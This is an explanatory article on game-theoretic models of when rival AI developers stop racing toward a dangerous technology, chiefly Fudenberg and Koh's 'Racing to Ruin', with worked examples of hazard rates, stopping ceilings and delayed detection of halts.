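# When Rival Developers of a Dangerous Technology Stop: Observation, Trust and Ruin

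## What decision does each developer face?

When rival developers race toward a dangerous technology, each earns more the further it gets ahead, but every advance raises the chance of a disaster that would end all their earnings. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study when such rivals stop. The same models can describe states in an arms race, but recent models mostly concern companies building artificial intelligence (AI).

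Two heads of AI companies described their side of the problem at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* reports that he replied "I think so", but added that a halt by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". In a separate session, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he expected AI to match human abilities in one to two years and wished the world had the five to ten that Hassabis expected. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to have "an enforceable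 agreement where they slow down and we slow ...", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

Amodei's position had changed little by the end of the year. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on 6 December 2026 that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but said "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable.

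### Income and danger

The economists Drew Fudenberg, of MIT, and Andrew Koh, of Columbia, took the Davos remarks as the starting point for the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). The model reduces the race to two firms that start level and advance their technology at the same steady pace. Each firm chooses only when to stop. At every moment a firm earns an income, which rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. A firm that stops can never resume development, but it goes on earning from what it has built, and its income falls afterwards only if the rival carries on. Fudenberg and Koh justify making the decision permanent by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, which is plausible for a company that closes a laboratory but much less so for one that agrees to wait six months.

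Each firm must weigh its income against the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' income. Fudenberg and Koh's examples are an AI system that rapidly improves itself beyond human control and one that enables a malicious user to build a deadly pathogen. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and it depends only on the frontier, the technology level of the more advanced firm. A firm that stops alone is therefore still at risk, because its rival is still moving the frontier.

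A developer without a rival would gain from a little more development as long as it raised all later income by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it brought. A rival complicates this decision, because a developer that declines the risk may still bear it if the rival goes ahead, and may lose customers as well.

### The hazard rate and the unknown danger level

The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that disaster has not yet happened. Suppose it stays at 0.2 a year. The rate applies only to cases that have survived so far, so the chance of disaster within five years is less than 5 × 0.2, or 100%. Of 1,000 imaginary copies of the race, about 819 survive the first year, 670 the second, 549 the third, 449 the fourth and 368 the fifth. Disaster strikes 181 copies in the first year, not 200, because the rate acts continuously on a shrinking number. The chance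 of surviving t years is e^(−0.2t), where e is about 2.718, so for five years it is e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of disaster is 63%. If the rate changes, the total of the rate over time replaces 0.2t in the exponent.

The 368 surviving copies are out of danger if both firms stop after the fifth year. If neither ever stops, the number of survivors falls toward zero and the disaster happens with probability one, which is what "ruin" means in the title of Fudenberg and Koh's paper.

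The danger ends as soon as development stops, and a second way of describing the same risk shows why. Suppose disaster strikes at a certain level of development, but nobody knows which. Each advance of the frontier tests new levels. As long as nothing has happened, the danger level must lie further on, and the hazard rate is the chance that it lies within the next small step, divided by the length of that step. After a halt, no new levels are tested, so the risk is zero. A laggard also adds no risk by catching up to levels the leader has already reached. The two descriptions give the same probability of disaster for any pair of stopping dates, and a developer's decision does not depend on which one is true.

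How the hazard changes as the frontier advances depends on what people believe about the danger level. If their beliefs follow an exponential distribution, the hazard is constant, so having advanced safely so far doesn't change the risk of the next step. If they think the danger level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the hazard rises because fewer possible danger levels remain. It is 0.1 per level at the start, 0.2 at level 5 and 0.5 at level 8. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as the frontier advances.

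The model leaves out two real possibilities: systems already built might cause a disaster years after the last advance, and safety research might make a given level less dangerous for those who reach it later. In the model, waiting therefore helps only by avoiding the risk of moving to a level no one has reached before.

### Time, plans and equilibrium

Income that comes later counts for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a steady income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/0.1 = 10 today. Danger works like extra discounting, since next year's income arrives only if the disaster has not. With a hazard of 0.2 that never ends, the two rates add up to 0.3 and the same income is worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In symbols, a firm's payoff is

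U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rs − Λ(s)) · π(own level at s, rival's level at s) ds,

where r is the discount rate, π the income, and Λ(s) the hazard accumulated up to time s. Λ stops growing once both firms have stopped.

A stopping time is the date at which a firm stops. It may be never, and it can depend only on what the firm knows by then. A strategy specifies what the firm will do in every situation that could arise. For example, a firm's strategy might be to continue until year five, but to stop at once if its rival stops after year three. The instructions for situations that never arise matter as much as the rest, because a firm decides whether to stop by considering how its rival would respond.

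A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This kind of equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose one firm threatens to race forever unless its rival stops within a year. If the rival believes this, stopping may be its best choice, and the threat never has to be carried out, even if doing so would be ruinous for the firm that made it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium from every point onwards, including points the players never reach.

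In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, updates them by the rules of probability wherever the strategies allow, and chooses the best action given those probabilities at every point in the game. Fudenberg and Koh use subgame perfection when halts are visible immediately and perfect Bayesian equilibrium when they are not.

"When Rival Developers of a Dangerous Technology Stop" begins by assuming common knowledge of rationality. This means that each firm does what is best for itself given its beliefs, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. A firm that stops because it expects its rival to stop in response is relying on this assumption.

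### Two games that look alike

A reader can see the strategic problem without the passage of time if each developer chooses only once. Let each receive 10 if both stop. A developer that continues alone raises its own income by half and cuts its rival's by half, while if both continue their advances cancel out. If anyone continues, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. When that chance is 10%, the average payoffs, A's first and B's second, are these:

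| Chance of disaster 10% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 4.5, 13.5 |
| A continues | 13.5, 4.5 | 9, 9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns more by continuing (13.5 against 10, or 9 against 4.5), and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 9, though both would have had 10 by stopping. Now let the chance of disaster be 50%, with everything else as before:

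| Chance of disaster 50% | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 2.5, 7.5 |
| A continues | 7.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

If A is sure that B will stop, it now prefers to stop too, since 10 is more than 7.5. If A expects B to continue, it still prefers to continue, because stopping alone would leave it with the same danger and half the income. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both stop and one where both continue. With these numbers, A should stop only if it thinks the probability that B will stop is above one half.

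With these incomes, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of disaster reaches one in three. Fudenberg and Koh find the same switch in their full model: at low risk a firm develops whatever its rival does, and at high risk it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. An outsider can easily confuse the two games, since in both everyone would rather stop together and nobody wants to stop alone. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives at Davos as caught in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. That is equally true of an assurance game. The games differ in whether a company would continue if it were certain that the others had stopped. Taken at face value, Hassabis's "I think so" is the answer of a player in an assurance game. It is weak evidence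 because, as Nonzero pointed out, it is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree. The discussion under the LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions another possible game, a "deadlock" at very low risk, in which both sides would rather race than pause together.

The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever continues. In the assurance game, it can be enough for one developer to stop where the other can see it. If A has visibly stopped and B can still choose, B gets 10 by stopping and 7.5 by continuing, so B stops too. A can foresee this, so it can safely stop first. In the first table, B would get 13.5 by continuing, so it would continue even after seeing A stop.

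### What a rival can hide

A may not know whether B has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a halt is conclusive but arrives after a random delay, so if A has heard nothing, B may still be racing or may already have stopped. Meanwhile, a firm that has stopped waits for an answer while its income falls and the danger continues.

How far B has got is a separate question. A company can have a capability for some time before outsiders learn of it, and a developer that wrongly believes it is behind may take risks it would otherwise refuse. Fudenberg and Koh leave most of this out. Their firms advance at the same known pace, so the level of any firm still racing can be worked out from the date alone. Researchers have needed other models to study hidden progress.

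Finally, A may not know whether B is a rational firm that would answer a halt with a halt, or what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy" type, which continues whatever happens. In the first version of their paper, they call a firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust", and the speed at which news of a halt travels "transparency". Better inspection improves transparency without necessarily improving trust, because an inspector who confirms that a laboratory is at work does not learn whether it would close if its rival did. Amodei's December remarks touch on transparency in the demand that a freeze be verifiable, and on trust in his low estimate of the chance that China would join.

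Most of these modeling ideas are decades old. The theory of patent races began, in Fudenberg and Koh's account, with models by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in which each firm decides once how much to invest in research. Reinganum (1982) let firms vary their effort over time, though on a schedule fixed in advance. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) then let firms watch and respond to one another, which introduced preemption (acting early because the rewards go to whoever moves first), leapfrogging, and laggards who become discouraged. Fudenberg and Koh keep the competitive incentive to lead, but because the firms in their model share the risk of disaster, they ask how far the frontier moves before everyone stops rather than who wins. Their model also draws on the war of attrition, a contest in which waiting harms both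 sides and each prefers that the other give way first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the continuous-time version in 1974, and Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) used a related model for firms leaving a declining industry, each hoping to be the one that stays. Two developers who would both like to stop, but who are slow to notice when the other has stopped, are in much the same position, except that the frontier keeps moving as long as either continues.

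## Where do rivals stop when each sees the other at once?

In the baseline model of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, and both know how income and danger depend on technology. A firm's technology level is the number of years it has spent developing. In the version of 17 August 2026, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier cannot pass one level, the ceiling, or stop below another, the floor. Anyone who knew the incomes and the hazard rate could calculate both. MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a later version, from November 2026.

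### The gain from one more step

If a firm stops after its rival has already stopped, its safe income of π a year is worth π/r, where r is the discount rate. If it instead continues for a short time h and then stops, all its later income is higher by a proportion gh, where g, the proportional gain, is the percentage rate at which the firm's income grows as it advances against a rival that stands still. But continuing also carries a chance of λh, where λ is the hazard rate, that disaster wipes out everything. The firm keeps earning while it continues, so it loses no income by delaying, and its value changes by about (g − λ)h × π/r. The discount rate therefore doesn't affect whether continuing raises the firm's value.

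With an income of 1 a year and a discount rate of 10%, stopping is worth 10. If the proportional gain g is 0.8 and the hazard λ is 0.5, continuing for a hundredth of a year adds 0.08 through higher income and subtracts 0.05 through the risk of disaster, so the firm should continue. It should stop once λ exceeds g.

The ceiling comes from making this comparison for two firms that are level with each other. It is the first level at which the proportional gain, worked out as if the rival were frozen where it stands, is no greater than the hazard:

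τ^R = the smallest t at which D_i log π(t, t) ≤ λ(t)

Here D_i log π(t, t) is a firm's proportional gain from advancing when it and its rival are both at level t. This calculation assumes the rival stays at t, so it overstates the gain while both firms are racing, because the rival will match every step. If even this overstated gain does not justify the risk, the actual gain cannot justify it.

Some of the assumptions behind the ceiling are mild. Income is always positive and grows slowly enough that its discounted value is finite. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm's proportional gain minus the hazard keeps shrinking as the firm pulls ahead, so once it reaches the point where it should stop, it will have no reason to continue beyond it.

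The proofs rely most on log-supermodularity, the assumption that a firm's proportional gain from another step is at least as large when its rival is more advanced. This is plausible where customers choose between two similar products, because a firm level with its rival can still win the other half of the market, while a firm far ahead already has most of it. It would fail if an advanced rival had locked in its customers, so that further progress by the other firm attracted almost nobody.

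### Why no equilibrium passes the ceiling

The proof of the ceiling (Proposition 1 in the paper) uses backward induction, which works out the last decision first, and then what a player who foresees it would do.

The last decision belongs to a firm that reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped at or below it. If the rival were also at the ceiling, the gain from one more step would be no greater than the hazard. Since the rival is no further along than that, log-supermodularity implies that the gain is no larger, and beyond the ceiling it is strictly smaller than the hazard, so the firm stops.

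If both firms, A and B, are still racing when they reach the ceiling, both stop there. If A stops, B sees it at once, finds itself racing alone, and stops too. A then has a safe income for ever against a rival at the same level. If A goes on, its best possible outcome is that B stays at the ceiling and the danger ends as soon as A stops. Even then A would do worse than by stopping at the ceiling, because the extra income from each further step doesn't justify the added risk. Anything else B might do would either lower A's income or prolong the danger. The same reasoning applies to B.

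At the ceiling the firms are in an assurance game, but both continuing is no longer an equilibrium, because whenever one firm stops, its rival can still decide whether to stop too. The proof would fail if news of one firm's halt took time to reach the other.

With two firms, the proof requires only that A is rational and confident that B would act rationally if left racing alone. This is a weaker assumption than common knowledge of rationality. B's beliefs about A don't affect B's response, because A has stopped for good by the time B responds.

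### Why no equilibrium stops below the floor

The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting level of zero. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist, although it may still have customers to take from that rival.

The firm that stops last has a rival at a level between zero and its own. By log-supermodularity, it gains at least as much from another step as a monopolist would, so it will not stop before a monopolist would. The frontier could end up below the floor only if both firms stopped there at the same moment, but then either firm would do better to wait an instant longer. If its rival stopped, it could go on alone to a level it preferred and earn a higher income. If its rival did not stop, it would have lost almost nothing by waiting.

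The floor and the ceiling coincide when a firm's proportional gain from a further level doesn't depend on its rival's level, for example if each further level raised the firm's income by 50%, whatever its rival had built. The frontier can then stop at only one level. In general the floor is below the ceiling, and several equilibria may lie between them.

### Stopping together or apart

The firms cannot stop at the same level anywhere below the ceiling because each would rather be the second to stop, which is also why they cannot stop together below the floor. Nor can one firm stop early while the other goes to the ceiling, because the early stopper could have raced to the ceiling too, with no more danger and a higher income at the end. So either both firms stop at the ceiling, or they stop at different levels below it.

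A firm may stop first, even though the firm that stops second always does better, because an early halt can make its rival stop sooner. Once the rival is well ahead, it has few customers left to win, so it soon reaches the point where another step isn't worth the risk. The firm that stops first gives up income in return for a better chance of surviving.

The outcome depends on whether a firm benefits from stopping first. Let L(s) be what a firm gets by stopping first at level s, when its rival then does whatever is best for itself. Proposition 5 of the paper shows that every equilibrium has both firms stopping at the ceiling if and only if L is higher there than at any earlier level.

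To see why, suppose this condition holds but A sometimes stops first at some level below the ceiling. A could have held out until the ceiling instead. Holding out could be worse only if B might stop first at a later level, where A would get no more than it gets now, even in the better position of second stopper. B would get still less as first stopper, and would accept that only if it feared that A might stop first even later, on worse terms again. Each early stop therefore depends on the threat of a later one with a lower payoff. The sequence cannot settle at a level below the ceiling, because stopping second is still clearly better than stopping first there. It cannot approach the ceiling either, because the payoffs would have to fall toward the highest value of L. No such sequence can exist, so nobody stops early.

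If the condition fails, there is an equilibrium in which one firm is expected to stop first. That firm stops at the level that suits it best. Its rival waits for it to stop, then continues to its own best stopping point. The model does not determine which of two identical firms stops first.

### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the theory with two firms that compete for market share. A firm at level x earns a prize proportional to its market share times e^(βx). Its share is e^(γx) divided by the sum of the two firms' values of e^(γx). With β = 0.3, the prize for a given share grows at a rate of 30% per level. With γ = 1, a firm one level ahead of its rival has 73% of the market. Let the hazard at level x be 0.2e^(0.4x), so it starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 levels.

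When the firms are tied, the proportional gain is β + γ/2, or 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the growing prize and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard reaches 0.8 when e^(0.4t) = 4, so the ceiling is t = 3.47. When the rival is stuck at zero, a firm's proportional gain is 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1). This gain falls as the firm's lead grows, and it equals the hazard at t = 1.91, which is the floor.

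If the two could instead bind themselves to a single stopping date, the customers they take from each other would cancel out, leaving only the 0.3 from the growing prize. They would agree to stop at level 1.01, where the hazard reaches 0.3.

The hazard accumulated by level t is 0.5 × (e^(0.4t) − 1). It reaches 1.5 at the ceiling, so the chance of disaster by then is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. The table shows each firm's payoff if both stop at the given level, with income starting at 1 a year and the 10% discount rate that Fudenberg and Koh use in their charts.

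| Both stop at | Level | Hazard there | Chance of disaster by then | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 10.0 |
| The best common date | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% | 10.5 |
| The floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% | 10.1 |
| The ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% | 7.3 |

Only the last row is an equilibrium. The payoff from stopping first rises from 2.1 at the start to 3.8 at level 1.01, 6.1 at level 2.5 and 7.3 at the ceiling. Both firms therefore always go to the ceiling, and they end up worse off than if neither had begun.

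Perfect observation does not solve this problem. If one firm stopped at 1.01, the other would see it and continue to 2.34, earning a payoff of 14.1 and leaving the first with 3.8. Below the ceiling, the firms are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, where one firm's halt makes the other more willing to continue. A firm will immediately match its rival's halt only once the hazard has grown as large as the gain from overtaking, and by then most of the damage may be done.

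Fudenberg and Koh chose these parameters to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from any industry, so 78% is not a forecast. The gap between what the firms do and what they would agree to depends on how strongly customers respond to a lead (γ). If γ were zero, the firms would always split the market evenly, and the floor, the ceiling and the best common date would all be 1.01. As γ increases, the ceiling rises steadily but the best common date stays at 1.01.

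With the other parameters unchanged, the firms stop at the same level until γ reaches about 1.8, and beyond that they can stop at different levels. At γ = 2.5, for example, the ceiling is about 5.1, but in one equilibrium the firms stop at about 3.9 and 4.2, which reduces the chance of disaster from 97% to 89%. Fiercer competition makes it worthwhile for one firm to stop before its rival, but only at a level far more dangerous than the original ceiling.

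Another example, in the paper's online appendix, gives a smaller chance of disaster but the same kind of failure. Two manufacturers each choose how much to produce, and development lowers their unit costs. In one version the hazard is constant at 0.5, unit costs start at 1, and the highest price any customer would pay is 5. The floor is then 0.511 and the ceiling 0.588, with chances of disaster of 23% and 25%. The manufacturers take all of this risk to get ahead of each other. If they could agree on a common stopping date, they would not begin at all, because cutting both firms' costs together raises profits only just fast enough to match the hazard at the start, and more slowly after that.

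The ceiling may also be infinite. In the market-share example with γ = 1, this can happen if the hazard stays at 0.5 at every level. Tied firms always gain 0.8 from another step, and the hazard stays below that gain. Racing for ever is then an equilibrium, even though each firm can see exactly what the other does. Each firm gets 3.3 from racing for ever, compared with 2.4 if it stopped alone at the start and 10 if both stopped there. Perfect observation therefore limits the race only if development eventually becomes dangerous enough relative to what a firm can gain by taking the lead.

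### When the firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard at every level and agree on it, but real developers may disagree widely about it. In the market-share example, suppose A correctly believes the hazard starts at 0.2, while B believes it starts at 0.1 and grows at the same rate. A's ceiling is 3.47 and B's is 5.20. If A stops at 3.47, B carries on to 4.40, by which point the true chance of disaster is 91%. A can no longer count on B to stop as soon as A does, so the proof fails at the lower level.

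If each firm knows what the other believes, the proof works again at 5.20, where either firm would stop if left alone. The frontier is still bounded, but by the more optimistic firm's ceiling. Agreement about the danger is therefore valuable in itself, because evidence that persuaded B to accept A's estimate would lower the ceiling from 5.20 to 3.47 without changing either firm's income or the technology.

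Firms might also learn about the danger by watching one another, which would give them a reason to wait that the baseline model leaves out. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy AI systems that carry a safety risk. They find that an advantage to being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms can also delay too long to benefit from their rivals' experiments. Their model is about deployment rather than permanent halts, so it does not show where Fudenberg and Koh's firms would stop if they could learn this way. It suggests, however, that uncertainty about the danger need not speed up a race.

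### When one firm starts ahead

The two firms are identical, which excludes the common case of a leader and a laggard. As with differences in belief, if the firms differed only in income, the frontier could not pass the higher of their two ceilings, as long as both knew that ceiling. A head start changes more, because a laggard adds no danger by catching up. If the leader stops, the laggard therefore has no safety reason to stop until it has drawn level. The leader would have to expect to lose its advantage even if the frontier never moved again, which makes stopping first less attractive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for such gaps in a model where firms can pause and resume. In the cautious strategies they study, the firm that is behind always races to catch up.

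### More than two firms

Proposition 1 extends to any number of firms. If one of three firms stops at the ceiling, the other two see it. Each of them knows that if it also stops, the last firm will see that and stop too. The same reasoning applies with more than three firms.

The extension requires stronger assumptions about the firms' beliefs than the two-firm proof does. With three firms, A must believe that B and C are rational and that each trusts the other to respond rationally. Every additional firm adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs. Such trust may be reasonable to assume between two well-informed companies, but it becomes less so as the number of firms grows, and one firm that misjudges the others can keep the race going.

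More firms can also raise the ceiling. In the market-share example, a firm tied with one rival has half the market left to win, and a firm tied with nine rivals has nine-tenths. If the same formula for market shares applies to ten firms, the proportional gain at a tie rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the ceiling from 3.47 to 4.48. The chance of disaster by the ceiling rises from 78% to 92%. The date the firms would agree on stays at 1.01, however many there are.

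*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also gives market structure a large role in its model of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, firms above a critical market size race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, and consolidation can improve welfare. Each firm makes a single decision about speed and safety, so no firm can respond to another's halt, and the result does not depend on the backward induction that produces Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling.

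### When every active developer adds to the danger

In the baseline model, danger depends only on the frontier, so two firms are no more dangerous than one. This assumption is less reasonable if each laboratory could have its own accident.

In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise with the number of firms still developing. They find that the frontier is still bounded for any number of firms, and that the bound depends only on the hazard created by a single active firm (Proposition 11). This is because the last firm still racing compares its gain with the danger it creates by itself. If that firm would stop at a given level, the others can rely on its response and stop there too.

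Suppose that in the market-share example the hazard is twice as high while both firms are developing and returns to its original value when only one is. The upper bound is still 3.47. If both firms raced to it, the accumulated hazard would be 3 instead of 1.5, and the chance of disaster 95% instead of 78%. They might not go that far, because a firm that stopped would halve the hazard at once, whether or not its rival followed. Proposition 11 gives only an upper bound, so it does not determine how much sooner the firms would stop.

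## What changes when a halt is noticed late?

The ceiling holds because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to see the halt and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival learns of the halt only after a random delay and keeps racing until then. This delay can make ruin an equilibrium even between two rational firms that would both have stopped if they could observe each other's halts immediately.

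News of a halt arrives at a constant detection rate, ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. If ω is 2 a year, the average delay is six months, but 37% of halts go unnoticed for longer than that and 14% for more than a year. There are no false alarms. The delay affects only news of a halt. Fudenberg and Koh discuss secret progress separately in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### What silence means

A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. Suppose firm A thinks there was an even chance that its rival B stopped on 1 January, and news of a halt takes six months on average to reach A. If A has heard nothing by 1 July, it should put the probability that B has stopped at 27%, and by the end of the year at 12%. The faster news usually travels, the more A can infer from silence. A can infer nothing from the absence of a disaster, because its own racing would have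 moved the frontier at the same pace whether or not B had stopped.

When the news comes, A learns that B has stopped but not when, so it doesn't know how far B got. This can matter below the ceiling, where A's best stopping point depends on B's level, but above the ceiling A stops at once whatever B's level is. Fudenberg and Koh guarantee this by assuming that once the hazard has caught up with the proportional gain of two tied firms, the gain never overtakes it again.

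### The wait after stopping first

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm at level x whose rival is at level y earns e^(αx − βy) a year, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The firm's income rises at a rate of 50% per level of its own progress and falls at a rate of 25% per level of its rival's, so each firm's income grows at 25% a year while both race. The hazard λ is constant at 1 a year, and the discount rate r is 10%.

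The hazard exceeds the proportional gain from the start, so the ceiling is zero, and both firms would stop at once if they would learn of a halt immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest reading the example as the part of a longer race that begins when the firms reach the ceiling.

Suppose A stops at the start, when its income is 1 a year, and B hears about it a year later. During that year, B's progress cuts A's income to 0.78, and there is a 63% chance of disaster. If disaster doesn't strike, B then stops, and A earns 0.78 a year forever. After discounting and allowing for the risk of disaster, A's halt is worth 0.55 from the year of waiting and 2.59 from the years that follow, or 3.14 in total. It would have been worth 10 if B had stopped at the same moment as A. The 3.14 also depends on B stopping once it hears the news, because a rival that never stopped would leave A exposed to that risk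 indefinitely.

### Racing forever or stopping first

Whether a firm should accept this wait depends on what it would get otherwise. If both firms race forever from level t, each gets

V_R(t) = ∫_t^∞ e^(−r(s−t) − Λ(s) + Λ(t)) · π(s, s) ds,

where π is income and Λ the accumulated hazard, as before. If one firm stops at t and its rival continues until it hears the news, after a delay X, the firm that stopped gets

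V_S(t, ω) = E[ ∫_t^(t+X) e^(−r(s−t) − Λ(s) + Λ(t)) · π(t, s) ds + e^(−rX − Λ(t+X) + Λ(t)) · π(t, t+X)/r ].

E is the average over all possible delays. The integral is the firm's income while it waits, and the last term is the safe income it earns once its rival has stopped. This formula applies at or above the ceiling. Below the ceiling the danger lasts longer, because a rival that hears the news may still continue for a while.

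Faster news of a halt raises the value of stopping first but doesn't change the value of racing forever. If news never arrived, stopping first would be worse than racing, because the firm would face the same danger with a lower income. If news were almost instant, stopping first would be worth nearly as much as a joint halt, and above the ceiling a joint halt is better than racing forever. The critical detection rate, ω̄, lies between these extremes and is the highest detection rate at which stopping first is no better than racing forever at any level.

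Below ω̄, racing forever is an equilibrium (Proposition 8 in *Racing to Ruin*). If A expects B to race until B hears of a halt, A can either race forever or race to some level and then stop. The second plan's value differs from V_R only by the gap V_S − V_R at the level where A stops, discounted for time and for the risk of not reaching that level. If the gap is never positive, A never gains by stopping, and the same is true for B. Neither stops, so neither hears of a halt, and disaster comes with probability one.

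In the example the integrals reduce to fractions, measured in years of current income:

V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 = 1.18

V_S(ω) = (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β) = (1 + 10ω)/(ω + 1.35)

These values are the same at every level, because nothing in the example changes except the scale of income. Setting them equal gives

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

Racing forever is therefore an equilibrium only if a rival takes 15 years or more on average to notice a halt. A halt that nobody ever notices is worth 0.74, and a joint halt is worth 10. The table shows how the value of being the first to stop rises between these two figures.

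| Average delay | Detection rate ω | Chance the news arrives before the disaster | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|---|---|
| News never arrives | 0 | 0% | 0.74 |
| 15 years | 0.067 | 6% | 1.18 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 33% | 3.24 |
| 1 year | 1 | 50% | 4.68 |
| 1 month | 12 | 92% | 9.06 |
| 1 week | 52 | 98% | 9.77 |

At the critical rate, the rival learns of the halt before disaster only one time in sixteen. That chance is enough because a joint halt is worth so much more than racing forever.

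The 15-year figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the delay is random. With an exponential delay, rivals notice a few halts almost immediately, and nearly all the benefit of stopping comes from those cases. If the delay were fixed and known, racing forever would become an equilibrium at about 2.3 years. So racing forever would be an equilibrium if rivals always learned of a firm's decisions after three years, but not if the delay were random and averaged three years, which is well short of 15.

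Fudenberg and Koh require r to be greater than α − β, but the parameters they plot violate this condition, with r at 0.1 and α − β at 0.25. The condition would matter if there were no danger, because an income growing at 25% a year and discounted at 10% has infinite value. With a hazard of 1 a year, the firms discount future income at a total rate of 1.1, so all the values in the example stay finite.

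Ruin also requires that the hazard doesn't grow too large. In the market-share example, where the hazard rises without limit, ω̄ is zero. At a high enough level, racing forever is worth so little that even a small chance of a joint halt is worth more, however slowly news of a halt arrives. At the ceiling of that example, with an average delay of one year, stopping first is already worth about 4.2 years of current income, and racing forever only about 1.1. The firms must therefore stop eventually, but the chance of disaster is 78% by the time they reach the ceiling.

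### Ruin is one equilibrium among several

Noticing a halt late makes ruin possible but not inevitable. Fudenberg and Koh point out in a footnote that racing forever is only the worst equilibrium below ω̄, and that both firms stop in some other equilibria.

In the example, both firms stopping at the start is an equilibrium at any detection rate. If A expects B to stop then, A does not need to see it happen. A gets 10 by stopping too. If it kept racing until it learned that B had stopped, it would get 6.9 with an average delay of one year, and only 1.7 if it never found out. Below ω̄ the firms are therefore playing the assurance game again, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

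Faster detection helps by removing the bad equilibrium. In the example, this happens exactly at ω̄ = 1/15. Above that value, every equilibrium has both firms stopping in finite time (Proposition 13 in the online appendix). Suppose instead that both might race forever. After a long enough silence, A could be nearly certain that B either had already stopped unseen or would never stop first. If B had already stopped, A would do best to stop at once. If B was going to race until it noticed that A had stopped, A would still do better by stopping first than by racing forever, since ω is above ω̄. A would therefore stop in either case, which contradicts the assumption that both might race forever.

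### A short war of attrition

Above the critical rate, each firm would rather stop first than race forever, but would prefer that its rival stop first. A firm that has stopped loses income until its rival notices, while a firm still racing gains ground. Past the ceiling, the two are in a war of attrition. A firm should stop at the ceiling if halts are noticed immediately, but if they are noticed late, it may do better to wait in case its rival stops first.

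How long the firms wait depends on what each can gain by outlasting the other. In the example, with an average delay of a month in noticing a halt, stopping first is worth 9.06 to a firm. If its rival stops first and the firm races on until it learns of the halt, its payoff from the rival's stop onward is worth 9.60, so outlasting the rival gains it 0.54. While neither stops, the firms add to the danger and cancel out part of each other's progress, which lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.60 in the first month. A firm will therefore keep racing only if it expects its rival to stop within roughly a month.

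Faster news reduces the gain from outlasting the rival but leaves the loss from another day of joint racing unchanged. In the example, the gain is about (α + β)/(rω), or 7.5/ω, and the loss from joint racing starts at (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5 a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if each firm expects the other to give way at a rate of about ω, which makes the expected wait about 1/ω. If news travels ten times as fast, the firms will hold out for about a tenth as long.

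Some delay of this kind can happen even when both firms know exactly when the race will end. With an average delay of a month before a halt is noticed, one equilibrium has both firms race for 33 days past the ceiling and then stop together, which adds a 9% chance of disaster. Neither gains by stopping on the first day, because its rival would probably take weeks to notice. Stopping early makes even less sense as the agreed date approaches, since the rival is about to stop anyway. If the date were much later than day 33, a firm would do better to stop alone at the start, so the plan would no longer be an equilibrium.

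### How far past the ceiling?

Fudenberg and Koh prove a general limit on the overshoot, the distance by which the frontier passes the ceiling (Proposition 9). It depends on two numbers. Let m be the lowest rate, anywhere above the ceiling, at which a rival's progress reduces the income of a firm level with it. Let M be the highest rate at which a firm that has stopped can lose value while it waits, counting both the hazard and the erosion of its income. The proof works if the detection rate is above

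ω_cap = eM(r + M)/m.

In every equilibrium the average overshoot is then at most

1/ω + eM / (m(ω − ω_cap)).

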